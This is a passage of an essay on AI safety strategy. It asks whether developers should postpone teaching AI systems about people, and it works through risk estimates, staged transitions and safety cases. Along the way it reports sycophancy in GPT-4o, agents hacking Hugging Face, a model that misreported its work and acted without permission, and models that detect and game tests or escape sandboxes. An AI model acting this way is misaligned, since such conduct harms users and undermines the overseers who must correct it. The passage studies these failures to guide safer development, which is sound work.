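A restricted phase could lower t by giving developers time and better tools, such as the proofs and secure chips that a restricted system might supply. It could also lower t by easing competition. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it had paused training of its most capable models, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Developers who attempt a transition under such pressure will be tempted to cut testing short. If the restricted phase had given one careful group a secure lead, or had brought its rivals into an agreement, developers could take the extra year to test.

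Whether postponing helps also depends on how people use the time, and the same phase could leave the world less stable. Restricted systems would produce new weapons as readily as new medicines if their owners asked for them, and governments that feared a rival's system for designing alloys might race to build their own.

Shah thinks science-only systems are less risky than systems trained on human feedback when they are slightly above human ability, but more frightening when they are far above it. If he is right, r depends on how capable the restricted systems are. Developers could at least hope that human feedback had taught a system to really try to help people, whereas a science-only system that began to study people would have had no such training.

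The most valuable tools may need the level of ability that worried Shah. Garrabrant wasn't sure, but he thought running his tree of simulated people would probably take a system far beyond human ability. So developers who wait for better tools may be raising r in order to lower t.

Suppose developers stop at a modest level of capability, where r is 3% and the tools bring t down to 14%. The total risk is 16.6%. If they continue until the tools bring t down to 8%, but r climbs to 12%, the total rises to 19% even though the transition itself is much safer. That is only slightly below an s of 20%. A restricted phase therefore needs a stopping point, and the developers would have to choose it before they knew what a stronger system could have invented for them.

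### Mistakes made while the systems are weak

Developers who teach values early also make their mistakes early, often with systems too weak to do lasting damage. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

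OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No test that could block the release measured sycophancy, so the company went with the test scores and the users' feedback and released the update. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

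This was a small-scale failure of value learning, because users' approval was a proxy and the model learned to please them at their own expense. It wasn't harmless, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some people relied on it for deeply personal advice. But OpenAI could fix it because the older model was still available and the new one did nothing to prevent its removal. The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the scores looked good.

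A project whose systems only design alloys would have no incident like this to learn from. Its developers might not discover that training on approval ratings rewards flattery until a much stronger system flatters them.

As a rough illustration, suppose a mature value learner could have ten hidden faults, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. If years of experience with weaker learners have exposed seven of the faults, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. In the example above where t had to be below 7.9%, postponing would be worthwhile with that experience but not without it.

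Developers working with weak systems learn only about the faults that weak systems have. Pan's traffic experiment showed that a new fault can appear abruptly as systems grow, so developers have to keep practising as they build stronger ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use, although it had been through the usual tests. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

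Practice with strong systems does more harm. In July 2026, misaligned OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws the lesson that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. That lesson is useful, but OpenAI learned it from an attack on another company. Failures like this belong in s, so anyone who counts the lessons as a benefit of the early path must also count the harm done in learning them.

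A restricted phase also does not have to end the practice completely, because the term covers only the most capable systems in use. Weaker assistants could keep working with people throughout, and developers could keep correcting them for flattery. Developers would then reach the transition with experience, in some cases decades of it, but all of it would come from systems far weaker than the ones they were about to change.

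### Failures that come close to human values

Kumar and Garrabrant had a more disturbing reason for postponing human models. Developers might try to build a system for one bounded task but get it so wrong that the system pursues some objective without limit. In that case, Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer the objective to be something abstract, such as solving puzzles, over anything connected to what people want.

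A commenter beneath their essay explained the preference with two imaginary machines. One makes as many paper clips as possible and, if it becomes powerful enough, will probably kill everyone for the raw materials. The other maximises something close to happiness. Its goal concerns human brains, so it has a reason to keep people and do things to them. Many of the ordinary ways to get that goal slightly wrong might look like torture.

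The closest thing to an example is the reversed sign in OpenAI's training of GPT-2, which another commenter cited as a reason to take the danger more seriously. The model needed a lot of information about human taste to produce output that bad.

Other readers of the essay were not persuaded that a near miss is worse on average. One pointed out that the paper-clip machine would threaten other agents with suffering if threats got it more paper clips. A machine with a slightly faulty version of human values might still have enough compassion to refrain, or might give the minds it experimented on something like an anaesthetic. This reader thought the answer depends entirely on which failures are plausible, which is very hard to say. Another reader found both machines fairly implausible.

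Kumar and Garrabrant listed threats against a system that cares about human values among the risks from bugs. A commenter replied that no bug is necessary, because anyone with goals can be threatened through those goals. If so, better engineering wouldn't remove the problem, and it would begin whenever a system first cared about people.

Postponing human models removes all or nearly all near misses on human values from the restricted phase. For example, a system that designs alloys would produce terrible alloys if the sign of its goal were reversed. But the danger returns when developers give a system a goal concerning people, and a system taught about people late would be more capable by then.

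The earlier calculation can include near misses. Suppose that one in twenty failures of value teaching, early or late, is a near miss ten times as bad as an ordinary disaster. The average failure of value teaching is then 1.45 times as bad as a failure in the restricted phase (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45). With s at 20% and r at 5%, the limit on t rises from 15.8% to 17.4%, so near misses favour postponing slightly. Worse near misses would raise the limit further, but never above s/(1 − r), which is 21.1%. In that extreme case, only near misses matter and the restricted phase causes none, so postponing helps only if the later attempt to teach values is about as safe as the early one. The limit is 1.1 points above s because a disaster in the restricted phase would prevent the transition.

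A restricted phase could directly help prevent the sign error. The requirement that a higher human rating produce a higher reward is an exact statement about a program, and a restricted system might prove that the training code satisfies it. No proof about the code would show that the ratings capture what people want, so the subtler near misses would remain.

### When waiting has a value of its own

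Even someone who expects t to be no lower than s might want to wait, on the principle that people should put off decisions they can't undo. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out when this principle holds. They considered whether to preserve a natural area or build on it, when building is irreversible and nobody yet knows how valuable the area will be.

Suppose a town can dam a valley. The dam is worth 60 if the valley is ordinary, but does a net 40 of damage if the valley feeds the next town's wells. Each case is equally likely, so building now is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 on average. The town could instead wait a year, at a loss of 5, survey the water and build only if the valley is ordinary. That is worth 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 25 on average. The extra 15 comes entirely from deciding after the survey, so even a town that doesn't mind gambling should prefer to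 wait.

If nobody does the survey, the town learns nothing during the year. It builds anyway and ends up with 10 − 5 = 5, so it would have done better not to wait. Waiting also fails if another town dams the river in the meantime.

It is doubtful that a restricted phase would meet either condition. The important question is whether a method of value learning works, and developers can't answer it by watching a system design alloys. They would have to run experiments with learners that have human models, which a strict version of the plan postpones.

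Developers who postpone human models could also lose the choice of whether to add them. Another developer might release a powerful system with human models. The restricted systems might become so useful and capable that their owners no longer dare to change them. And if developers spend many years designing systems around the absence of human models, adding them might mean starting again.

The argument also assumes that only one of the options is irreversible. Teaching values to a weak system is fairly easy to undo, as the return to the older version of GPT-4o showed. The irreversible step on the early path comes later, when developers let a powerful value learner act after they have lost the ability to stop it. The restricted phase also has irreversible steps. If a system without human models finds a cheap way to make a dangerous pathogen, its owners can switch it off, but people who have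 read the recipe will still know it. Option value therefore supports caution about powerful systems on either path. It favours postponing human models only to the extent that the effects of powerful systems without them are easier to reverse.

### Making the transition in steps

Developers could lower t by dividing the transition into reversible steps. The most obvious way is to begin with less capable systems. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Meanwhile, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it used smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour and collect more evidence of alignment. In a new build, developers would naturally start small. For an upgrade, they would need to have kept an older, weaker version of the alloy system, which they could teach about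 people before changing the current one.

Developers would also need a way to measure capability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed common standards to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, with the limits moving as confidence in safety methods grows. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. For a restricted system, perplexity would be misleading. A system trained on almost no human writing would predict such writing very badly, however good it was at chemistry, and would appear weak until developers trained it on more.

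Developers can also start by having an AI learn only modest things about what people want. In a 2015 essay, Paul Christiano distinguished narrow from ambitious value learning. A narrow learner works out the immediate aims behind a task. It might learn that a transit planner wants to finish the night timetable by Friday and avoid making anyone's journey longer. An ambitious learner works out what someone wants in the long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if that person were no longer there.

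Mistakes about a timetable are easier to catch because the planner will notice a missing train, whereas no planner will live long enough to notice that an ambitious learner has misjudged what the city's residents would want after centuries of reflection. A narrow learner also leaves the large decisions to people, which would be one way for human values to shape the future without being written into a machine. Shah took a similar position in 2021. He disliked the idea of inferring all human values and then giving an agent the universe to optimise, but he was comfortable with using related methods for bounded tasks.

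Shah thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on what its developers ask it to do, and he suggested rating this from 0 to 10. Developers could use this scale to plan a transition. The alloy system might first learn which of two finishes customers find easier to clean, and much later help to settle a dispute between a factory and its neighbours. Developers would check for signs of manipulation after each step before starting the next. But a very capable system can do great harm in pursuit of a narrow aim. To finish the timetable by Friday without doing anything terrible, a system has to know a good deal about what people would consider terrible.

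At every step, developers could test an isolated copy first and keep the previous version ready to restore. How much restoring it would repair depends on what the new version has already done. If an upgraded planning system has been running a city's transport, its owners can restore the old weights in a day, but that won't remove a bridge built to its plans or reverse home sales it persuaded residents to make.

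OpenAI already works in stages. It trains and tests models in sandboxes, then lets employees use them, and then releases them, with a safety review before each move. It relies most on containment during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and it thinks that frontier training should have no live internet access. It also tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. As a model gets more access, the company depends more on the model's own good behaviour, and a staged introduction of human models would follow the same pattern.

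Such reviews sometimes stop a release. GPT-6.1 Astra was to follow OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in the autumn of 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest with users about what it had done and more inclined to press on without permission. OpenAI withheld it and planned to train the same underlying model again. This is encouraging because the testers found the fault before the public did, but it involved a model that showed its faults under testing.

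How much safety several tests add depends on whether they fail together. A reader of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay illustrated this with three safeguards that each work 60% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they always fail together, it stays at 60%. Human models could push a staged transition towards 60%, because a system that understands its testers well can use that understanding to pass every test, whereas one that doesn't may pass one test by luck and fail the next.

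### Putting the argument in writing

Developers could be required to write down, before each step, why they believe it is safe. Engineers in other dangerous industries call such a document a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending the practice to training, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities keep changing what the argument has to cover and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

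The proposed procedure includes some ways to challenge or stop a training run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, a member of another team would look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. Each of the senior leaders who then review the case could veto the run. If someone later found a problem that undermined the case, such as a new security flaw, the company would carry out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

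Some of the technical measures would suit a transition well. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes live monitoring that alerts a person on call and can pause a run automatically. This would have helped the GPT-2 researchers who slept through their accident. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds at which this blocks further progress. For an upgraded system, those thresholds would be among the most important in the document, because human models provide the ability to recognise a test. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a transition would need a separate case for letting the system out of training.

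A safety case can also rest on an assumption that is itself in doubt. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case for systems trained by debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge rewards the better answer. It assumes, among other things, that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. Developers can test this assumption for questions about bridges, but for questions about what people want, most of what they are trying to establish is whether human judgements reward the right answer.

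The debate sketch also requires developers to show that the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at its expected rate of error. This becomes harder as systems grow stronger. A value learner that makes a million decisions a year, with a serious mistake in one out of 10,000, will make 100 serious mistakes a year. Developers could accept that many from an assistant that books appointments, but not from a system that directs every factory in a country.

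Adding up small risks is another difficulty. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes a case for a real system that defended a few dozen small claims and then argued that the risk was low for each of nine ways things might go wrong. Nine low risks can still add up to too much risk for a transition. If each of the nine had an independent 1% chance of ending in disaster, the total would be 8.6%, above the 7.9% limit in the earlier example. A safety case for a transition would therefore have to include an estimate of the total risk, and nobody yet knows how to make one with any precision.

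### The original programme under better protection

Under these precautions, developers train a weak system on what people want in small tasks, find and correct its mistakes, and only then make the next system stronger or give it more ambitious tasks. They would teach values the same way without a restricted phase. A careful transition therefore amounts to carrying out the same process later, with restricted systems available.

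The programme's risk, t, is then the original risk, s, modified by the circumstances in which it runs. If s is again 20% and r is 5%, the new circumstances have to reduce the programme's risk by about a fifth to make up for the restricted phase. If r is 10%, they have to reduce it by 44%. If r is 5% but a failed transition is twice as bad as an early failure, they have to reduce it by about 60%.

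Starting with weak learners helps especially in this last case. Their failures would be small and mostly repairable, much like GPT-4o's, so the average failure would no longer be twice as harmful. If this made transition failures exactly as repairable as those on the early path, the limit on t would rise from 7.9% back to 15.8%. The advantage lasts only while the new learners stay weak. Even a small learner, if it could give orders to the restricted systems, would have their power without their long record of testing.

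Some of the protection also doesn't depend on restricted systems. OpenAI already uses smaller runs, isolated training, staged release and written safety cases with models that learned about people from the start. These precautions lower s as well as t, so they don't count in favour of postponing. Only benefits that developers couldn't get without a restricted phase count, such as a secure lead over their rivals or a tool that only a general scientific AI could invent. If narrow programs like AlphaFold could supply the same tools, developers could teach values early and use those programs for protection, without running the risk r.
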